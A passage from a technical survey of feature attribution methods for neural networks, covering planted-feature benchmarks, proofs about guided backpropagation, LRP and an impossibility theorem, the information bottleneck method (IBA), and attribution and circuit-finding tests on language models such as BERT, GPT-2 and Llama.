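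The squares method also had the best ROAD scores of four methods on the watermarked images and the worst on the original CIFAR-100. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP also performed differently on the two datasets. But the correct attribution for the original photographs is unknown, and ROAD has its own biases, so the disagreement doesn't show which result is wrong. The dummy methods show that someone could cheat on a planted benchmark, and that a method not designed to cheat may score higher by accident if its maps have the right shape. Testing with several kinds of planted feature, as Zhou and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

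The usual reply is that these tests can only expose bad methods. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which fails on a simple, fully understood network is unreliable on a complicated one, but they don't claim that passing proves a method faithful. This argument is mostly convincing, but some failures may be specific to the toy network. Integrated gradients failed in AttributionLab because its black baseline was the wrong background colour. Photographs have no single true background colour, so the result shows that the baseline matters but not how much harm a black baseline does in photographs. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they tested no transformers.

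FunnyBirds is less exposed to this objection because it uses ordinary networks that learned from data. When Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured parts, their results barely changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Their later scores allow a rough check of whether the results carry over to photographs. Across the 19 methods run on both, the FunnyBirds ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the ranking on photographs after extra training. The ranking from progressive removal, which uses the same photographs, has a correlation of only about 0.37 with that ranking. Part of the agreement with FunnyBirds must come from the shared procedure of removing one thing at a time, but the artificial birds were evidently no worse a guide than a standard benchmark on real images.

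Zhou and colleagues suggest that before analysing the real model, developers train a similar one on their own data with a planted feature and check that their attribution method finds it. A hospital worried that its model relies on timestamps could add one to its X-rays, randomise the labels, and see whether IBA or Grad-CAM highlights the timestamp. This tests the method on the architecture, image type and kind of shortcut that matter to that user, regardless of the method's average rank elsewhere.

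## What can be proved about attribution methods in general?

Researchers have so far had more success proving that some attribution methods are flawed than proving that any method is faithful. Proofs explain why guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP barely respond to the class they are supposed to explain. An impossibility theorem shows that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. The theorem doesn't apply to IBA, which is closely related to an older heuristic and differs from it mainly in its penalty term.

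### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, with all weights drawn at random from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. They proved that, given enough filters, the network's plain gradient looks like random noise, while guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained.

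To see why, take a small patch $y$ of the image. Let $w_i$ be the filters, and $V_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$'s response at that patch to the class score. Guided backpropagation gives the patch

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\;w_i.$$

The condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, and on average these point in the same direction as the patch. The factors $\max(V_i, 0)$ are never negative, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. In the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as positive, and the contributions cancel. The copy keeps the patch's pattern but loses its contrast, so a faint texture appears as strongly as a bold edge.

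Small filters make it easy to obtain a copy of the image. On the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 when each covers 3×3 pixels in three colours. In a network without convolutions, where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters. The deconvolutional network, which applies only the backward ReLU, produces noise in the simplest case but also recovers the image when the network being explained includes max-pooling.

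The argument is looser for trained networks. Their early filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map looks like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues observe that in VGG-16, the weights leading into two randomly chosen neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar histograms, and they infer that every class gets almost the same map. This doesn't strictly follow, since two neurons can have the same histogram even if their weights are arranged differently, but the experiments support the conclusion. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

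### Why several forms of LRP nearly ignore the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identified a different failure in methods that pass only positive contributions back through the network. These include LRP-α1β0, a common form of LRP, and two related methods, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop. At each layer, these methods multiply the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

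Suppose that a network has two neurons per layer and that every layer uses the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of "cat" starts from the scores $(1, 0)$ and an explanation of "dog" from $(0, 1)$. One layer down, the scores are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. After five layers they are about $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$, and the two heatmaps would look the same. This happens because each layer mixes the scores further and never subtracts anything to separate them again.

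Sixt and colleagues prove that an endless product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^{T}$. The proof requires that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Multiplying any starting vector $v$ by this product gives

$$c\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c,$$

so the class affects only the overall scale of the map, or at most its sign. Normalising the map for display removes the scale.

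Real networks have a limited number of layers, so experiments are needed to measure how far the convergence goes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also found convergence in PatternAttribution, for which they couldn't prove it, and in LRP with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. This setting includes negative terms, so such terms don't always prevent convergence. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input, was the only modified backpropagation method they tested that didn't converge. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it converged when they removed this link.

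Deng and colleagues extend the convergence result to guided backpropagation, but Sixt and colleagues are more careful. They note that the method's extra ReLU makes it nonlinear and that it fails in a different way, which Nie and colleagues had already analysed.

These results are a good reason not to use such maps to find out why a network chose one class over another, but they don't show that the remaining methods are faithful. Deng and colleagues stress that the principles used so far, such as sensitivity to the output and to the weights, can only falsify a method, and that nobody has found a general condition sufficient to verify one.

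### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a person refused a loan may want to know whether to raise or lower some feature of the application, and a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy the completeness axiom, under which the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and a simple form of linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

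Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline value 0, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{11}{9}x & \text{if } x \le 0.9 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.9. \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly increases the output of $f_A$ and decreases the output of $f_B$. Conversely, two models can behave identically around $x = 1$ and have any two scores, because changing the output at 0 changes the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since we can choose a model in which only the feature of interest matters.

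The general theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size. Suppose that a user tries to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Then

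$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it already does as well as the theorem allows.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that integrated gradients is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. One of their examples is the family $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is equally likely to be 0.9 or −0.9, the score has the opposite sign to the slope for about 31% of the models. Their proposition puts the error between 25% and 50% for every distribution in which the average squared baseline is between ½ and 1. That is too general,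 because a single baseline of 0.87 meets this condition and gives the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. The error rate depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as the benchmark results do.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, though, so the image results are weak evidence of whether a map finds the right region.

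The theorem shows that methods that satisfy two popular properties can fail to answer a practical question. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once. A recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is closer to their description. It claims, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The intuition is that if two features are nearly copies of each other, retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change. This limits what one can say about all the models that fit a dataset, but it doesn't prevent a faithful attribution for one fixed network.

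### Ways round the theorem

The problem disappears for linear models, where the common methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it also disappears for the gradient in a small enough neighbourhood, where the gradient perfectly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail even there, because their scores depend on what the model does at the baseline.

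A user can still answer other questions with the score. In the example above, the score of 1 is the amount by which the output of either model would fall if the feature were replaced with its baseline value. Iselborn and colleagues drew the same distinction between gradients and integrated gradients.

The most general solution is to skip the attribution and query the model. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output never changes faster than its input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test would be impractical for a watermark of realistic size. But a hospital that only wants to know the effect of removing the whole watermark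 can remove it and run the model once per image.

### Does the theorem reach IBA?

The theorem doesn't apply to IBA, because IBA isn't complete. Its scores are in bits and can't be negative, so they need not add up to a change in the network's output. The Narrowing Information Bottleneck also starts from information theory, but it amounts to integrated gradients on a hidden layer, which is complete and linear. The theorem should therefore apply to questions about that layer's activations if the layers above it are flexible enough.

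The theorem doesn't apply to IBA, but that isn't evidence that IBA is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues say that methods that optimise a mask, as IBA does, often do better in tests than SHAP and integrated gradients, but that mathematical results on when mask-optimising methods can be trusted have been hard to obtain.

A similar counterexample seems possible for IBA, which runs the network on noisy activations. Two networks could differ only in a tiny region around the original activations of one image. With noise on 401,408 activations, a sample would almost never land in that region, so IBA would produce practically the same map for both networks. Yet a slight change to the image might raise one network's output and lower the other's, and we couldn't tell from the map which way a network's output would move.

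IBA's zeros are better supported because one can check them by running the network with the mask in place. This is close to Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to define the task precisely and then query the model about it.

### How close IBA is to a heuristic mask

Deng and colleagues sort attribution methods into seven families by their formulas. They place IBA in the same family as meaningful perturbation, a method that Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017. Meaningful perturbation learns a mask that blurs parts of an image so as to change the prediction. The family's general formula looks for a small set of features $S$ whose removal lowers the output as far as possible:

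$$\min_S\; f(x_{\setminus S}) + \lambda_1 |S| + \lambda_2 R(S).$$

The last term, $R(S)$, is a regulariser that steers the search towards masks with some desired property. In meaningful perturbation, it is the mask's total variation, which favours smooth masks. According to Deng and colleagues, the members of the family differ mainly in the regulariser.

This formula hides one other difference. It removes features to destroy the prediction, whereas IBA keeps features to preserve it. In the OR model with both inputs on, the first approach has to select both inputs, while the second needs only one. To compare the penalties, one can turn the older objective round so that it also preserves the prediction, as extremal perturbation does. Let $m_i$ be the share of pixel $i$ that the mask keeps, and $x_m$ the masked image. The objective is then

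$$\min_m\; -f(x_m) + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m),$$

where TV is total variation. IBA's objective, written out for one image with activations that lie $r_i$ standard deviations from their means, is

$$\min_\lambda\; -\log p(y \mid Z) + \beta \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\lambda_i, r_i).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\lambda_i, r_i)$ is the information that activation $i$ passes at mask value $\lambda_i$. Both first terms reward a strong prediction of the target class. IBA also encourages smoothness, but it blurs the mask during the fit instead of adding a term. It works on a hidden layer and replaces what it masks with noise, while meaningful perturbation works on pixels and replaces them with a blurred copy. Meaningful perturbation penalises the total of the mask values, while IBA penalises an estimate of information. Schulz and colleagues say IBA differs from rate-distortion explanations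 in the same way, by penalising shared information instead of the size of the mask.

The two penalties favour different masks. For activations one standard deviation from their mean, the older penalty is the same whether the mask keeps one at 0.9 or two at 0.45, because both total 0.9. IBA's penalty is 2.21 nats for the single activation and only 0.70 for the pair. IBA therefore favours letting several faint signals through, as long as the network can still use them. Its penalty is also higher for unusual activations than for ordinary ones, while the older penalty is the same for both.

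Information theory thus determines the penalty's shape and unit, but the guarantee about zeros holds for any mask that preserves the prediction. It is unclear whether the penalty also improves the maps. The original IBA paper compared IBA with ten baselines, none of which optimises a mask. Extremal perturbation, which does optimise a mask, did better than IBA in some later tests and worse in others, but these tests don't isolate the effect of the penalty because extremal perturbation masks pixels and IBA masks activations. A cleaner experiment would replace IBA's information term with the sum of its mask values and change nothing else.

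Other unification results show where methods disagree. Deng and colleagues report a proof that fourteen methods, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, several forms of LRP, occlusion and Shapley values, all divide up two kinds of effect, those of single features and those of features acting together. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$$

at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The single effects are 1 and 2, and the joint effect is 3. Shapley values split the joint effect and give $(2.5, 3.5)$. Occlusion gives the whole of it to each feature, for scores of $(4, 5)$, which add up to 9 although the output rose by only 6.

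Deng and colleagues treat this as a flaw in occlusion. Their principles require a method to distribute each effect exactly once, and only among the features involved. Six of the fourteen methods satisfy these principles, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. But occlusion's score of 4 is exactly how far the output falls when one removes $x_1$ alone, and the Shapley value gives the wrong number for that drop.

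### Do axioms make an attribution faithful?

The argument for axioms is that they don't depend on a benchmark. Sarpong and Commey point out that a property such as completeness is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every dataset and architecture. Deng and colleagues advise practitioners to favour methods with strong theoretical support, with Shapley values as the prime example. They add that a method is more likely to be sound if it fits many of the seven unified formulas. Shapley values fit five and integrated gradients fits four. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because the number of ways to rewrite a formula has little to do with whether it describes a given network. Shapley values and integrated gradients are also the two best-known methods covered by the impossibility theorem.

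These methods have often had disappointing results in removal tests. Zhang and colleagues remark that even "theoretically iron-clad" methods, meaning integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, score relatively low. Defenders of the axioms have two plausible replies.

Poor test results for these methods may be due to the tests themselves, which tend to reward smooth maps over the scattered ones that integrated gradients produces. The choice of baseline value may also be responsible, since it determined whether integrated gradients passed or failed on the hand-wired network. DeepSHAP's results may also be poor because it only approximates Shapley values and may not satisfy their axioms exactly.

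Good evidence supports both replies, so low removal scores alone don't refute the axiomatic methods. But the reply about baselines also weakens the case for axioms. Integrated gradients satisfies the same axioms whether its baseline is good or bad, so the axioms can't explain why a good baseline makes it more faithful. Choosing a good baseline requires knowledge of the data and the network that no axiom provides.

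Some axioms also protect users less than they might expect. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that for any model, one can construct another with identical outputs and substantially different gradients. The outputs can be identical only on the data, since functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients, so the axiom doesn't apply to these two models. But auditors usually check only the data, so models that seem identical to them can have quite different attribution maps.

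Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair if nobody has said what the attribution map is for. But if a hospital asks whether its detector would still report cancer with the timestamp removed from the X-rays, the question has a correct answer, and running the detector on the edited X-rays will show which method's map predicted it.

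## Do the findings carry over to language models and to the internal parts of transformers?

The findings only partly carry over. Bottleneck methods have done well on language models in tests that their own developers ran, first on BERT in 2020 and then on the internal components of GPT-2 in 2025. Recent tests of word attribution in larger models do not include bottleneck methods, and neither does the main benchmark for internal components, where gradient-based methods lead. Tests on language models also have familiar problems. Random attributions sometimes score as well as established methods, and the results depend on how the test removes words.

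### The bottleneck on BERT

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang and colleagues applied IBA, with few changes, to BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained BERT to classify texts, added noise to the activations after one of its 12 layers, and fitted a mask to each text. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of activations at that layer, so summing the information over the list gives one score per token.

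They compared IBA with LIME and integrated gradients on four datasets: film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News), and two sets of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other (MNLI and RTE). They removed the highest-scored 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. They ran this test on BERT without the bottleneck, so the added noise could not lower the probability directly.

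| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

IBA outperformed both competitors on three of the four datasets, by a large margin on IMDB and MNLI and a small one on RTE. It came last on AG News, though no method had much effect there. Jiang and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they conclude that IBA outperformed both competitors on all four datasets.

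The choice of layer may also explain part of IBA's lead on IMDB. The comparison used layer 9, which was one of the three best layers in the same kind of test on 1,000 IMDB reviews. By layer 9, attention has repeatedly moved information between tokens, so a token's score partly reflects the words around it. CoIBA's masks for vision transformers have the same weakness.

### Removal scores that reward keeping more words

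Deleting words produces unnatural text, so Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Instead of deleting the top words, the test keeps each word at random with a probability equal to its attribution $s_i$, and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the next token given the full text, $P'$ its probabilities given the altered text, and $P_0$ its probabilities when every embedding is zero. The soft sufficiency score is

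$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P')\big)}{H(P, P_0)},$$

where $H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The soft comprehensiveness score, Soft-NC, removes each word with probability $s_i$ instead and divides the resulting distance from $P$ by $H(P, P_0)$.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can improve its sufficiency score just by giving every word a higher attribution, because the model then sees more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and plain attention weights kept 17. Random attributions scored 0.132 on the sufficiency metric Soft-NS, higher than all six established methods. Only Huang and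 Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raises every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, suppose one method scores two words 0.64 and 0.16, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The first keeps 0.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. At $\pi = 0.6$, the correction takes the square root of the first method's scores, which gives 0.8 and 0.4, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

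The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B covered eight methods and five datasets. On sufficiency, all eight now beat random attributions on average, but no method was best overall. Integrated gradients scored 0.504 on one model and 0.458 on the other, compared with 0.500 and 0.467 for the plain gradient, so its axioms brought no consistent advantage.

Comprehensiveness separated the methods poorly. On one model, every method scored between 0.490 and 0.520, and random attributions scored 0.499. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on the second model it would have come fourth without BoolQ, a dataset where several scores were above 2.

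Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan say the model might need context to do the task, or the methods might rank the top words badly. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but a text with some embeddings set to zero is still an out-of-distribution input.

### Comparing highlighted words with random words

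In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty test attribution methods by comparing them with random attributions. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction remains. They then do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and report the win rate, which is how often the method's set does better. Chance would give a win rate of roughly 50%.

Attention weights and gradients were tested on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, for 56 combinations of method, model and task. When the test deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations, 14 of which used gradients. In one positive review, the gradient ranked "a" and "movie" above "gorgeous" and "seductive".

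The finding that a third were worse than chance is less alarming than it sounds, because half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. Only two were below 40%, the cutoff for clearly unfaithful in Basu and Chakraborty's chart. Counting ties as losses also lowers the win rate when a text is so short that a random set often contains the same words.

Basu and Chakraborty found that replacing the other tokens instead of deleting them sometimes reversed the result. They filled the gaps with pieces of other texts from the same dataset, excluding words that would reveal the label. On a sentence-pair task with Llama 3.2, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. On the longer IMDB reviews, replacement raised attention's win rate in the same model from 71.3% to 91.8%. They recommend reporting both versions and trusting a result more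 when the two agree.

*ICE* also measures how much the highlighted words overlap with the words that people had marked as evidence. For three models, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value, which supports the argument that plausibility can't stand in for faithfulness. *ICE* provides little evidence about principled methods, though, because it leaves integrated gradients out of its tests on the large models to save memory and tests no bottleneck method.

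### LRP and leaving out one word at a time

LRP has a stronger claim to a theoretical basis than attention weights, since its scores always add up to the output. Researchers disagreed about whether it also gives equivalent networks the same scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP, a recent version for transformers, can give equivalent networks different scores. This happens because attention multiplies activations together, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors.

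Take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If a network first computes $x_1x_2$, half of the relevance goes to $x_3$ and the rest is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$. If it first computes $x_2x_3$, the scores are $(12, 6, 6)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(8, 8, 8)$ in both cases. Leaving out any one input lowers the output to 0, so all three get a leave-one-out score of 24.

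The experiments compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that treats the attention weights as constants. On BERT with film reviews from SST and IMDB, CP-LRP's scores correlated better with the effect of leaving out each word, while AttnLRP did better in insertion and deletion tests. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

You et al. suggest that part of the error comes from the softmax function, which converts raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Even when no word contributes anything, the softmax assigns weight to all of them, and AttnLRP then credits them. AttnLRP also uses a linear approximation of the softmax, which can miss the effect of removing a word.

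Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to words, so it also misses redundant evidence. A method that credits both copies of a repeated word would disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. AttnLRP's better deletion scores may partly reflect such cases, because deletion tests remove many words together.

### Using a bottleneck to find circuits

An attribution can also score a model's internal components. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough for a model to do a task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLPs (small networks that process each token separately), and the connections between them are called edges.

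Activation patching is the most direct way to score a component. It runs the model on a sentence, replaces the component's activation with its value from an altered sentence, and measures the change in output. ACDC, a search method, uses such replacements to test edges one at a time, and removes each edge unless doing so would change the output too much.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every replacement from gradients. If $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ for the original and altered sentences, and $h_v$ is the input to component $v$, the score of the edge between them is

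$$a_{u \to v} = (x'_u - x_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_v},$$

where $L$ measures performance on the task. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use a bottleneck instead. They mix the activation of each attention head with noise, as IBA does, but with one weight per head, and fit all the weights together to minimise

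$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y^{(n)} \,\|\, y_C^{(n)}\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

Here $y^{(n)}$ is the original model's output for the $n$th example, $y_C^{(n)}$ is its output with the noise, and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an estimate of the information that passes. Another version gives each edge its own weight. The circuit consists of the heads or edges with the largest weights.

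IBCircuit fits one set of weights to the whole task, while IBA fits a new mask to every input. IBCircuit is fitted to reproduce the model's own output instead of the correct label, so the fitting doesn't reward turning the model's mistakes into right answers. It also doesn't need altered sentences, which researchers otherwise have to design for each task. However, the guarantee about components with zero weight doesn't cover the final circuit, because the discarded components had small weights, not exactly zero.

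Bian and colleagues tested it mainly on GPT-2, with two standard tasks. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

When selecting edges, IBCircuit preserved the model's behaviour better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. When selecting attention heads, it did well on the names task with small circuits, but other methods did better with more than 90 heads. On the years task, ACDC did better than IBCircuit when the circuit was small. With circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2.2 million edges, IBCircuit preserved more of the model's preference for the right name than EAP did.

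One of their experiments tests whether the information penalty matters, which the comparisons of IBA with other mask methods left open. On the years task, they replaced the information penalty with a penalty on the probability that each mask value is above zero. The resulting circuits were about as good with fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse with more. This is some of the best evidence that penalising information produces better masks than penalising mask size. However, it comes from one task on one small model, and removing the penalty altogether made the results on the names task only slightly worse.

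### Gradients on the shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were the names task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and gave every component outside the circuit its activation for an altered input. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

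$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. Two measures summarise the results for circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means they behave like the model. The table gives the CMD for the three settings in which Mueller and colleagues could run all these methods. The last column comes from a small model they trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

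| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS, a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

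Across all the settings, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs did best on average. It uses integrated gradients, which is justified by axioms, so the result favors a principled method as well as gradients. Activation patching did surprisingly badly, even though it measures the effect of each edge exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and because the effects of single edges don't predict the effect of removing many together.

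The benchmark doesn't include IBCircuit. The most similar method in the table is UGS, which also fits a mask to preserve the model's output but penalises the size of the mask. UGS matched the gradient methods on GPT-2 but did worse than them on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. IBCircuit might also be at a disadvantage because it replaces activations with noise, while the benchmark replaces them with activations from altered inputs. EAP's CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when EAP used average activations instead of those from altered inputs.

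Later work hasn't settled the question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods, but it reports no results for a bottleneck. One of the best entries averaged three gradient methods with a learned mask and lowered the CMD for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice to 0.04. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to the gradient estimate, and the corrected estimate beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes IBCircuit, EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, so a direct comparison should now be easy to run.

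The benchmark's two measures can also disagree. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can make a circuit favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. If $F$ is 1.5 at every size, the circuit scores 1.5 on CPR, better than a perfect copy of the model (1), but 0.5 on CMD, worse than a perfect copy (0). *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that most of the CPR lead of one recent method, MAttr, comes from such overshooting. IBA had a similar effect on images when its masks removed evidence for other classes. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining what a model does.

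### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

Heads and MLPs often do several things at once, so many researchers prefer smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution methods can identify which of these features matter. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of short film reviews from 32,768 features in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the probe. They then strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

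For a probe with one hidden layer, the rank correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input were 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured size of each feature's effect were lower, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of them significantly predicted the direction of the effect. With a linear probe, the raw weights predicted the direction better than SHAP did (correlations of 0.41 and −0.05).

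Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. But the experiment is a harsh test, because the methods explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail if GPT-2 used the features differently than the probe did.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences themselves to know which features should matter. The methods identified the affected features fairly well when the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.52 when it deleted the only sentiment word. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in images, where attribution methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

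Sparse autoencoder features may also be a poor choice of unit. In a second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for where a model stores a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer. The features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

### Training with the bottleneck in place

IBA, CoIBA and IBCircuit all add noise to a model that never learned to work with it. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy argues that this casts doubt on their faithfulness, and trains a vision transformer with the bottlenecks already in place. The model has 12 layers with three attention heads each, and every head has its own bottleneck. A small encoder turns what the head would send to a patch into a noisy code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an update for that patch. Training minimises

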